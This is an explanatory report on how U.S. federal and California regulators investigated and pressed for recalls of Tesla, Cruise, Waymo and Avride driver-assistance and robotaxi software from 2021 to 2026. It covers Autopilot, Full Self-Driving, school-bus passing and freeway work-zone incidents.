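Investigators look for patterns in owners' complaints, crash reports, manufacturers' data and news stories. Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026 a petitioner sent the agency three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Granting a petition starts an investigation, not a recall, and many petitions fail. In December 2026 the agency rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration because it found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed, according to Lee-Jones's *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (2026).

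A case that goes the whole way passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff look for a pattern in complaints and crash reports | Defects office |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA asks the company for data and judges how common and how dangerous the problem is | Defects office closes the case or upgrades it |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA tests vehicles, studies crashes in depth and compares rival products | NHTSA closes the case or seeks a recall |
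| Recall request | NHTSA tells the company, in meetings or by letter, that it sees a safety defect | The company agrees or refuses |
| Formal decision (rare) | NHTSA issues an initial decision, holds a public meeting and may then order a recall | NHTSA's leadership, subject to the courts |
| Recall | The company files a defect report, notifies owners and pays for the remedy | The company designs the remedy |
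| Recall query | NHTSA examines whether the recall was adequate | Defects office closes the query or presses for more |

A company can recall its cars at any point, and sometimes does so after a few meetings with NHTSA. The agency usually conducts an engineering analysis before it pursues a recall, though news reports such as *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) often describe that step as required.

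NHTSA can also close a case without deciding whether a defect exists. In July 2026 it closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas that it had opened in 2022, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Owners had reported cars slowing suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane. NHTSA added its standard caveat that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

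### Why companies call recalls voluntary

Most recalls are legally voluntary. The company determines that its product has a defect and must then report it to NHTSA within five working days. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first make an initial decision, let the company and the public argue against it, and then issue a final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

Both sides have good reasons to avoid that. NHTSA would need to prove the defect, which could take several years, and the cars would stay on the road without a remedy in the meantime. The company would face a public meeting, possible penalties, and a government finding that lawyers for injured people could use against it. If it agrees to a recall, it writes its own defect report and chooses the remedy, which NHTSA does not approve in advance. So a company that learns NHTSA wants a recall will usually file one,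 often while stating that it disagrees.

A recall's legal status as "voluntary" doesn't show how hard NHTSA had to push for it. A manufacturer may recall cars because its own tests found a weak bolt before anyone complained, or it may give in after years of investigation. Carscoops' *Tesla Spent Two Years Calling Its Headlights Harmless* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Tesla recalled cars over a headlight fault it had called harmless for two years. Sinkewicz's *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (2026) reports that Tesla recalled nearly 3 million vehicles the same month over doors that may be difficult to open after a crash.

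### The Autopilot investigation, 2021 to 2023

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised that it would change people's idea of the future but cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention (AP, 2023).

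NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on June 8, 2022. By then the investigation had widened from why the cars failed to notice fire trucks to whether Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop watching the road. The agency sent Tesla long information requests dated August 18, 2022 and July 6, 2023 (NHTSA, 2024).

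Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. They set aside 489 because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the inquiry. They sorted the other 467 into three groups, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it.
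- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, for instance by nudging the wheel.
- In 145, the car left the road where tires had little grip, such as on wet pavement.

In its investigation, the agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. These crashes killed 14 people.

According to NHTSA, Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a great deal of control over the car, which made drivers confident, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak. The agency compared Autopilot with rival systems, tested vehicles, and concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

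Tesla has long argued that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on, and that responsibility stays with the driver. Neither point fully answers NHTSA's finding. The per-mile figures reflect mostly highway driving, and even a system that prevents many crashes can have a defect if a better attention check would have prevented more of them at little cost. The finding is also limited because, without mileage data, the 467 crashes do not show how often Autopilot drivers crash or how many would have crashed without it. But NHTSA was arguing about design, for which it needed a repeated pattern and a plausible cause, and it had both.

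NHTSA presented its case to Tesla in a series of meetings that began on October 16, 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall, number 23V838, covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. In the filing, Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and had decided on a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation, but it conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA has since quoted that concession as agreement with its findings. The AP described Tesla as pressured into the recall, which seems fair.

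The process took 28 months. The preliminary evaluation lasted about ten months, and the first of the autumn meetings came sixteen months after the upgrade. Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. Most of the time went to gathering evidence rather than persuading the company. A case about power steering moved somewhat faster. NHTSA opened an evaluation in July 2023 after owners complained that their steering had become heavy or failed. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and repaired them with a remote update. The agency did not close its file until June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

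Outsiders could see much of the Autopilot investigation. NHTSA published its crash totals and reasoning in April 2024, four months after Tesla filed the recall. But the talks that produced the recall were private, so the public cannot tell what remedy the investigators wanted or what they gave up to get one quickly.

### The remedy and the recall query

Tesla began sending the remedy to cars on or shortly after December 12, 2023, the day it filed, as part of software version 2023.44.30, according to Teslarati. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, sets out:

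- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who overrode the steering by accident would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably.
- Away from highways, the attention checks became stricter as the car approached traffic lights and stop signs.
- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
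- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved up the screen.

Tesla's recall repaired cars faster than an ordinary recall does, and owners did not have to visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, about 90 percent, by its first quarterly report, and 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025. By contrast, a seat belt recall from the same year, described in NHTSA's *Front Seat Belt Assemblies may be Missing* (2025), had reached about 84 percent of vehicles by the end of 2024.

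A high completion rate shows only that cars received the software. On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and, the same day, opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. They included all three kinds of crash from the original investigation, with nine frontal collisions, six crashes on slippery roads, and five after an accidental override of the steering. None of the 20 had a recorded injury, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

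The agency had also tested the new software at its research center. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new versions began warning the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do the least it could. The test involved only one condition, and a driver with an uncovered camera might get better warnings. But covering the camera is an obvious thing for an inattentive driver to do, and the recall was supposed to address misuse.

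Two other concerns apply to almost any software recall. The single-pull setting was off by default on cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it. A company can weaken a software remedy in its next update, which it can't do to a replaced airbag, so the agency has to keep checking what software the cars are running.

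In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain the technical or legal basis for not recalling cars over updates it had released outside the recall. One update was meant to reduce skids on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed crashes in turn lanes. Investigators had raised both problems with Tesla before it filed the recall. Tesla could reasonably reply that filing a recall for every change would delay improvements that benefit drivers. However, a recall obliges the company to admit a defect, write to owners and report its progress every quarter, and it gives NHTSA something to check. The public loses these safeguards if a company can repair serious faults through routine updates.

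The query still appears to be open more than two and a half years after NHTSA began it, and the agency does not seem to have announced either that the remedy works or that Tesla must recall the cars again. NHTSA closed its query about the seat-belt recall in less than a year, after investigators found no failures in repaired vehicles. An inspector can see whether a seat belt is properly assembled, but judging whether two million drivers now pay enough attention is much harder.

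### Whether the recall reduced crashes

The Autopilot history shows how NHTSA's power works and how long it takes, but not whether the recall prevented any crashes. The 20 crashes after the recall do not prove that it failed, because an effective warning could have prevented many others without stopping every collision.

An analyst could measure the update's effect by comparing crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA asked Tesla for the necessary mileage data, monthly from January 2021 until the recall and weekly afterward, broken down by whether Autopilot was on and whether the car had the remedy. The agency has not published a crash rate based on the answers.

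Even with the mileage, the comparison would be difficult. Nearly every car got the remedy within a few months, so few unchanged cars were left for comparison, and the owners who updated late may drive differently. In the same period, Tesla released other safety updates, some owners moved from Autopilot to the company's more advanced system, and news coverage may have made drivers more careful. Tesla could have gotten a much clearer answer by testing the new warnings on a random half of its cars for a month, but that would have meant withholding a safety remedy from the other half.

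### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can follow a route through city streets, obey traffic lights and make turns. Despite its name, the version sold to owners is Level 2 driver assistance, and Tesla now labels it "Supervised."

The main recall of Full Self-Driving came in February 2023, ten months before the Autopilot recall, and covered 362,758 cars with a beta version of the software. NHTSA had asked for it in January, telling Tesla that the system could roll through stop signs, go straight from a turn-only lane, enter intersections on a yellow light without due caution, and respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but decided within two weeks to file a recall, and again updated the software over the air. The Autopilot recall took 28 months, which suggests that a company agrees to a recall faster when investigators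 can identify specific illegal maneuvers than when they criticize how a system affects drivers' attention.

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a new evaluation of 2,882,566 cars because FSD was again breaking traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes. Eleven reports described FSD going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane, so a fault covered by the 2023 recall had apparently come back or had never been fully fixed. The software had changed a great deal since that recall, and a remedy written for one version may not work in the next.

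Investigators in this case want to know whether FSD sometimes acts so abruptly that even an attentive driver cannot stop it. In the frontal Autopilot crashes, by contrast, drivers had enough time to react but did not use it. Some owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and in at least some cases the car had come to a full stop at the red light before driving on. If drivers had no time to intervene, stronger attention checks would not help, and Tesla would have to correct how FSD drives.

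Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which helped investigators establish that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection. This may well protect the people who drive there, but it doesn't show whether the same weakness exists elsewhere.

NHTSA sent Tesla its questions on December 3, 2025, with a deadline of January 19. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for five more weeks to answer some of them, and the agency agreed. Tesla argued that three large requests in short succession, one of them part of an inquiry into its late crash reports, were "unduly burdensome," and it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). The requests may have been burdensome, but the delay also shows how much the agency depends on the company it is investigating, because Tesla holds the videos, software logs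 and mileage data. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case since.

The other FSD investigation concerns poor visibility and has gone further. NHTSA opened it on October 17, 2024 after four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. By then the agency had found nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Chakraborty. FSD relies on cameras alone, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The cars have software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact.

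Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, investigators still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told them that limits in how it labels its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so there could be more than nine crashes.

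In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for internal emails, test records and other material connected with a company document titled "Radar Saves Us." The agency wanted to learn what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras when it designed the warning software, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The title is suggestive, but the document's contents are not public, and it may express a view that other engineers had good reason to reject. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and gave Tesla until August 12 to reply. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No recall appears to have followed by early December, three years after the fatal crash.

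A third inquiry ended without a recall. NHTSA examined "Actually Smart Summon", which lets owners move a parked car by phone, in nearly 2.6 million Teslas after reports of several crashes. It closed the case in April 2026, after Tesla updated the software. By then NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes, mostly minor scrapes at low speed, with no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Routine updates seem proportionate to such minor damage, but they would be harder to defend in the red-light and visibility cases, where people have been hurt or killed.

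### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, raises a question about certification rather than defects. Manufacturers usually ask NHTSA for an exemption to put such a vehicle on the road. Tesla instead told the agency that it had certified the Cybercab as meeting every applicable safety standard. On September 3, 2026, it began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas.

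NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. An audit query checks whether a company has met its legal duties and does not start from a suspected defect. Investigators will examine the process and data behind the certification, especially how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

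Tesla would probably argue that a rule about where the brake pedal must go, or what a driver must be able to see in a mirror, covers only cars that have a driver, because it makes little sense for any other car. The counterargument is that the standards were written to bind every passenger car, and that Congress created exemptions, with a cap, for vehicles that cannot meet them. The cap would have little effect if each company could decide which standards had become irrelevant. Which argument is right probably depends on the wording of each standard.

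Self-certification allows Tesla to operate while NHTSA works this out, which could take a long time. The agency began a similar audit in March 2023, after Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had certified a vehicle without manual controls. It closed that audit on August 4, 2025, according to NHTSA's *CLOSING RESUME ODI REPORT IDENTIFICATION NUMBERS* (2025), and that same week granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. After 29 months, the agency had reached an arrangement with one company without settling the legal question for others. Tesla plans to add vehicles and locations gradually, so after a similar delay NHTSA would be dealing with a much larger fleet. If it then decided that the Cybercab violated a standard, Tesla would have to persuade the agency that the violation did not matter for safety or recall the vehicles, and a software update could not supply a missing part such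 as a brake pedal.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have spared NHTSA much of this dispute. Without it, the audit will depend on the wording of equipment rules. The defects office handles the question of whether Cybercabs slow down for schoolchildren, and the petition it took up in October covers those vehicles.

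## Cruise, Waymo and the power of state permits

Tesla owners kept driving while NHTSA investigated Autopilot, and taking two million private cars off the road would have been impractical. Robotaxi companies are easier to stop because they own their fleets, operate in a limited number of cities, and in some states need a permit that officials can suspend. Cruise and Waymo have each faced both NHTSA, which can investigate and press for a recall, and California regulators, who can order the same vehicles off the road immediately.

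### California's permits

A company needs approval from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California, and cities have very little say. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the vehicle and its technology and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the business of carrying passengers. Of the ten jurisdictions that Ahsan and colleagues compared, California had the most elaborate program. A company must renew its passenger permit every three years and send the commission its collision reports, an annual report on how often the automation disengaged, and quarterly reports on its operations.

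A permit also depends on the conditions in which the company has certified that its system works. The DMV can therefore take away the right to use freeways, for example, and leave the rest of the permit in force.

The DMV's regulations let it suspend a permit immediately and indefinitely if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. The company must then persuade the department that it has corrected the problem. At the federal level, NHTSA bears the burden of proof, and the vehicles stay in service while it makes its case. Even a recall doesn't require the company to take its cars off the road while it prepares the remedy it must provide.

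### Cruise, 2023 to 2024

Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival in 2023. It lost its driverless permits in California within three months of winning the right to charge for rides around the clock.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 10, 2023 | The utilities commission allows Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
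| August 18 | After a Cruise car collides with a fire truck, the DMV asks the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agrees |
| October 2 | A Cruise car hits a pedestrian and drags her |
| October 3 | Cruise meets officials and files its first crash report with NHTSA, which omits the dragging |
| October 16 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise cars behave around pedestrians |
| October 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, and the utilities commission suspends its passenger permit |
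| October 26 | Cruise stops driverless rides in every state |
| November 7 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 vehicles |
| November 19 | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigns |
| June 2024 | The utilities commission approves a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 30 | Cruise signs a consent order with NHTSA and agrees to pay $1.5 million |
| November 14 | Cruise admits to filing a false report and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
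| December 10 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but still struck her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and carried out a maneuver meant to clear the road after a minor crash. The car pulled toward the curb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

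The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. None of them mentioned it in those meetings. Staff planned to play a video of the whole event rather than describe it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. The DMV said it saw the video only as far as the first stop, learned of the dragging from another agency, and received the full recording on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. Quinn Emanuel did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

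Cruise's first filing under NHTSA's reporting order and its ten-day update both described the collision but not the dragging. A bad connection cannot explain these omissions, because the reports were written. NHTSA based its consent order on the omissions, and federal prosecutors based their criminal case on the first report. Cruise avoided a trial through a three-year agreement in which it accepted responsibility.

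The DMV was no better than NHTSA at finding out what had happened, since both relied on Cruise's account and recordings. But the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, and it did so 11 days after it says it received the full video. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA had opened its investigation a week before the suspension, but that did not take any Cruise cars off the road.

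Cruise's fleet had already stopped when the company issued the recall, which changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after certain collisions. In its filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's today would drive 10 million miles within weeks.

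NHTSA's consent order was more useful than the size of the penalty suggests. It required Cruise to give the agency details of its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet with it every quarter, for two years with an option for a third. Ordinary crash reports do not include mileage, and Cruise had to provide it only because NHTSA had caught the company leaving out information.

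The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more harm, because it halted the company's main service and led to the departure of its leadership and about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later resumed testing with safety drivers but never ran another driverless service for the public. Still, the DMV can't be said to have closed the company. General Motors said it closed Cruise because of the time and money a robotaxi business would need and because competition was growing, and it might have done so a few years later even if Cruise had kept its permits.

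### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began in Georgia and Texas, where California's permits did not apply. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 based on one media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had not hit anything, so the reporting order did not cover the incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that others had probably done the same thing.

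In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of August 20 that reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

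Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo approved a fix on October 30. Every affected car had the fix by November 17, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident. On December 2 the company's safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations but no collisions.

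Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify, and the recall did not change how any car drove. The recall put the fault and its cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check later.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the software updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." The district asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools at certain times. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had no permit she could suspend, but she emailed the company to ask whether it had paused those operations or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. NHTSA followed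 with formal questions on December 3 in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo declined the district's request, saying its recent fixes were sufficient and it would keep running in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported the company's claim that its cars were in twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo did not explain why it would not temporarily avoid schools, and its cars had committed another violation on December 1, two weeks after the last car got the fix, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

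A low rate of pedestrian injuries is a good reason to let the cars operate in general, but a weaker reason to refuse a request to pause them only at the places and times where they were known to make a particular mistake near children. A brief pause would have been a small burden for Waymo.

### A violation with a different cause

The violations continued into 2026. On January 12, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered no. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

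Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car did, which supports the company's point that people often break this law. The incident also makes it harder to conclude that the December remedy failed. That remedy stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, and this time the car did wait until a human gave it false information. Waymo could reduce such mistakes through training, a second check, or software that does not let a remote worker override what the cameras detect. It is less clear whether regulators can require all of these through a recall, because federal law covers defects in vehicles and equipment, while a worker giving a wrong answer looks more like a problem with how the company runs its service.

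NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, and most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

That finding shows that the remedy did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. The period before the remedy lasted about two months and the period after it nearly a year, during which Waymo's fleet grew. A count of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would show whether it did. Waymo's cars probably record enough data to calculate that rate, but NHTSA has not published one.

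The delay is harder to defend. The safety board published its account of the January incident in March, and NHTSA opened the query eight months later, well into the next school year. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA opened its query within five months of the recall.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but its cars soon had trouble with roadworks. In the Phoenix area, they drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones on May 18, according to The Washington Times (2026).

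Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and decided on June 8 to issue a recall because its software could let cars enter and drive in freeway construction zones. The filing attributed this partly to a failure to recognize the construction zone and partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. According to a copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating its cars on June 16. In an amended filing of July 2, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo accepted that driving at speed through such a zone makes a collision more likely.

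After freeway rides resumed later in the year, Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three of the cars drove into an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo car on Interstate 280 briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

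On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 entries (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

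Sources disagree about how fast the DMV acted. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame and Interstate 280 incidents to November 5 and 6. KQED places both in the following week, which fits better with the three entries for November 9 in Waymo's recall filing. The department therefore took between two and six days to act. But it did not tell the public until November 17, so for most of a week Waymo's passengers and other drivers did not know that the state considered the service an imminent hazard.

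*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended all freeway rides, including those in Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the two California areas where the company had offered them. On November 19, eight days after the DMV's order, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

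One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo had no software fix for it and was keeping its cars off freeways instead. The other concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. The company had finished updating its cars on November 6, two weeks before filing, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

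### What Waymo disputes

Waymo does not deny that its cars entered the closed lanes or passed the school buses, but it disputes how much these events reflect on safety. The company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 caused no collision or injury. It also cites a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that it was pausing elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" and would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

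"Isolated" is a poor description of eleven entries in about six weeks, months after a software update meant to prevent them. Waymo's argument about overall safety is stronger. If its cars crash less often than human drivers, a ban moves some passengers into more dangerous vehicles. But a low crash rate over many millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, and a construction crew has no protection from a car that drives through the cones at freeway speed. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars fail in work zones, because the company has not said how many open work zones they handled correctly.

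The DMV's order was at least narrow. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a human aboard. To get the restriction lifted, it has to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. The department has set no date for a decision, so the restriction could last indefinitely, but Waymo also gains nothing by declaring a remedy finished before it works.

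### Avride

NHTSA moved faster with Avride, a start-up that provides robotaxis through Uber, than it did with Tesla. The agency opened an investigation on May 6, 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to brake for slow or stopped traffic, and struck objects that partly blocked the lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, and one person suffered a minor injury, according to The Machine Record. NHTSA thought the behavior might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence."

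Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily declined, but on August 20 it filed a recall covering software that could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company planned to update all 223 vehicles by the end of August.

The process took 15 weeks, compared with 28 months for Autopilot. It was probably shorter partly because Avride's crashes were easy to describe, the company owned a small fleet that it could update in days, and it did not have to argue about whether a human driver should have paid more attention. But at least one of the crashes happened in December 2025, more than eight months before the recall. The remedy is too recent to judge. Waymo's school-bus recall was even faster, taking less than eight weeks from the start of the investigation, and its remedy did not end the violations.

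### State orders and federal recalls compared

| Case | Incidents that prompted action | State restriction | Recall filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, pedestrian dragging | October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | November 7, 2023 | Driverless service never returned |
| Waymo, school buses | From September 22, 2025 | None reported | December 10, 2025 | Violations continued |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | April 11 to May 18, 2026 | Unspecified restrictions after May 18 | June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again |
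| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | October 1 to November 9, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Freeway rides suspended, no software remedy yet |
| Avride, lane changes and braking | 16 crashes, at least one in December 2025 | None reported | August 20, 2026 | Too early to tell |

The DMV issued formal orders against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, 14 and 8 days before the related recalls. This timing suggests that a company decides more quickly whether it has a defect when it is losing business in the meantime. Tesla didn't have that incentive because it kept selling cars throughout the Autopilot investigation. The timing doesn't prove that the state caused the two recalls, since federal law already required companies to report a defect soon after identifying one.

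A regulator that acts within days may rely on incomplete evidence, and the company has little chance to reply first. That risk seems worth taking in these two cases, because the DMV had video of the Cruise crash and Waymo's cars had repeated a known failure. NHTSA's slower method would be easier to justify if the only evidence were one ambiguous clip.

Neither regulator has found a reliable way to ensure that a software remedy works. In the school-bus and June freeway recalls, Waymo described similar faults, in which the software put a reasonable aim, such as getting out of a bus's way or avoiding another hazard, above a rule it should have obeyed. A patch can correct the priorities in situations engineers have identified but leave them wrong in others. NHTSA does not test a remedy before a company installs it. The DMV can demand evidence before it lifts a restriction, but whatever checks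 it made before Waymo's freeway rides resumed in California did not prevent the autumn incidents.

The fleets keep growing, so each month that a faulty recall fix goes unnoticed exposes more people to it. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026.

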